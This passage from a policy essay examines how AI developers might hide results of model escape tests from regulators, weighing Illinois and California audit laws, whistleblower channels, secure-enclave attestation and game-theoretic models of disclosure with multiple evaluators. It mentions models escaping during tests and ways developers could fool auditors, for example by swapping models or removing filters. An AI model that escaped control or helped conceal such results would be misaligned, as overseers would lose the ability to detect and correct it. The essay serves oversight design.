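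### The audit rules so far

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require independent audits of the most advanced AI developers. Each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, and that the audit covers the company's compliance with the law and its internal controls for complying.

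A compliance audit may miss what Cedar is hiding. If neither the law nor Cedar's own safety framework required the escape test, Cedar could pass without mentioning the result. The audit's outcome will depend largely on whether auditors treat incomplete test records as a failure of internal controls.

Outsiders will also see little of what the auditors find. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year.

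Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce them. If an auditor had a one-in-ten chance of finding a hidden result, the expected fine for a first violation would be at most $100,000. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in under two hours. With these figures, the fine alone would put a developer close to the top row of the penalty table, though damage to its reputation could cost it far more.

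California's SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which "independent verification organizations" assess AI models. The governor approved it on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney's office says the law takes effect on 1 January and sets requirements for the organizations' expertise. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify them. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

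A voluntary system could still put pressure on developers. Once certified organizations exist and any large developer can hire one, a regulator can ask why a company hasn't. But a developer could hire an evaluator privately, read the report and keep quiet about it. The certified organizations could prevent this by publishing a list of every assessment they begin.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is less demanding for companies than Illinois's rules. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it adds little to the expected penalty for concealment beyond embarrassment. In the EU, signatories to the Code of Practice are already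 expected to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, but the companies can decide most of the arrangements themselves.

### Employees who know

Auditors have to find a hidden result, but some employees already know about it. Suppose each of these employees has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If five people know, there is about a 10% chance that at least one reports it. If 20 know, the chance is 33%. With 20, a penalty of 1 would have an expected value of 0.33, which is enough to make the developer disclose all but the worst results in the running example.

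Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), employees who use the channel must receive monthly updates, and directors must receive a summary every quarter. Employees can also call a state hotline. California's protections are weaker, and New York's law has none. An internal channel helps most when managers are hiding a result from the board, but employees need the hotline if the board itself wants the result hidden.

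Employees risk their careers by speaking up, so protecting them may not be enough. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes a worldwide system of rewards for reporting false safety claims, modeled on those the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of fraud. One of his examples is a laboratory that deceives auditors by choosing which model they see. Ideally, the system would rarely pay out, because companies would expect to be caught and so be deterred. Brundage warns that it could also tempt people to leak valuable secrets, spread false information or create the misconduct they then report.

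A strategic developer will respond by telling fewer people. If only two employees know about the escapes, the chance of a report falls to 4%. This secrecy also hurts the developer, because engineers can't fix a problem they don't know about, and it could make the model more dangerous. A signed statement of completeness helps employees expose concealment, because an engineer who has seen even one result missing from the report can then prove that the company made a false statement.

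### Proving which model took the test

Technical methods can help with a different kind of deception, in which a developer invents a result or tests one model and releases another. A *secure enclave* is a sealed-off part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into or alter. It can run a test and produce a signed record that contains the test, a code identifying the model, and the result. Tlaie and Farrell include enclaves among the safeguards that would let outsiders examine a model closely without being able to steal it.

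Such a record would stop Birch from reporting 3 escapes when it saw 30. By itself, it wouldn't stop Cedar from running the test ten times in the enclave and showing the regulator one record. If each record carried a serial number from a register that the developer didn't control, the regulator could see that some were missing. Cedar could still hide tests by running them on ordinary computers, unless the regulator could account for all of Cedar's computing.

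The record also has to cover the filters and hidden instructions around the model, and the system that decides which model answers a question. Abraham and Bucknall point out that most current rules apply to the model itself. A developer could therefore leave the model untouched and remove a filter that had kept the test score low. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring companies to disclose a change or repeat their tests when a product gains new abilities, its behavior drifts measurably, or the company replaces an important component. They also want legal protection for researchers who test models in the public interest.

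None of this proves that a test was demanding. An enclave would certify a half-hearted test as reliably as a serious one.

### More evaluators, and rivals

A second source of evidence changes what a developer chooses to disclose unless hiding and disclosing are both free. Kartik and colleagues show that when either has a cost, whether the developer discloses more or less depends on which cost is larger.

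When the expected penalty for concealment is 0.1, a developer that knows its model is at 0.29 is undecided about publishing, because the regulator will read its silence as 0.39. If an outside evaluator is also going to report, the developer expects the evaluator's evidence to pull the regulator's estimate down toward 0.29. The developer then gains less from silence, so it publishes. If the evaluator has a 50% chance of discovering and reporting a model's true level, this in effect doubles the penalty. Developers then conceal only results below 0.21 instead of 0.29, and the share concealing falls from 11% to 7.7%.

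Now suppose there is no penalty, every developer has a result, and disclosing it lowers the developer's payoff by 0.1, perhaps because it gives away trade secrets. Without an evaluator, developers below 0.2 stay silent, and the regulator reads silence as 0.1. A developer at 0.2 is undecided. Because it is better than the regulator's estimate, it would expect an evaluator to raise that estimate, which gives it a reason to stay silent and keep its secrets. With the same evaluator as before, which is honest and right half the time, developers stay silent up to 0.4. The regulator ends up knowing less, and its expected loss rises from 0.0007 to 0.0027.

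Kartik and colleagues prove the general result for several strategic senders with independent evidence. If there is a cost to concealing evidence, each sender discloses more when the others disclose more. If the cost is to disclosing it, each sender discloses less when the others disclose more. This holds whether the senders want the same thing or opposite things, and even when the regulator isn't sure what they want. Slightly lowering a disclosure cost for all the senders can leave the regulator worse off.

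Additional evaluators help when concealment costs a developer more than disclosure does, for example 0.2 on average compared with 0.1. A regulator should therefore establish credible penalties for concealment before it relies on outside evaluators to make developers more open. It can also announce that an outside evaluation will follow the developer's own report, because when concealment is costly, a well-informed second source makes the first disclose more.

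Rival developers may have a reason to criticize each other's safety claims, because each could gain if the regulator restricted the other's model. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) study sources with opposite aims that can exaggerate at some loss to themselves. The receiver chooses between two actions, as a regulator does when it allows or blocks a model. With one source, every case in a range around the bar for approval produces the same favorable claim, so some models below the bar get through. A second source that wants the opposite decision can challenge these claims, but it also adds its own exaggerations.

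Sanesi and Vaccari find that a second source helps the receiver if exaggerating has serious enough consequences for that source. A company that could accuse a competitor without consequences would be an unreliable source, but its accusations would be much more useful if it had to submit a repeatable attack on the competitor's model. An evaluator whose business depends on its accuracy has more to lose from exaggerating than the company would in either case. Sanesi and Vaccari also find that a very skeptical receiver can learn almost everything from a single source, and may then do better without a second one.

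Rivals also have reasons to keep quiet. A company that exposes a competitor's hidden escapes invites the same scrutiny of its own models, and might bring stricter rules for the whole industry. It can usually test only the version the competitor sells, so it cannot know what happened in the competitor's internal tests.
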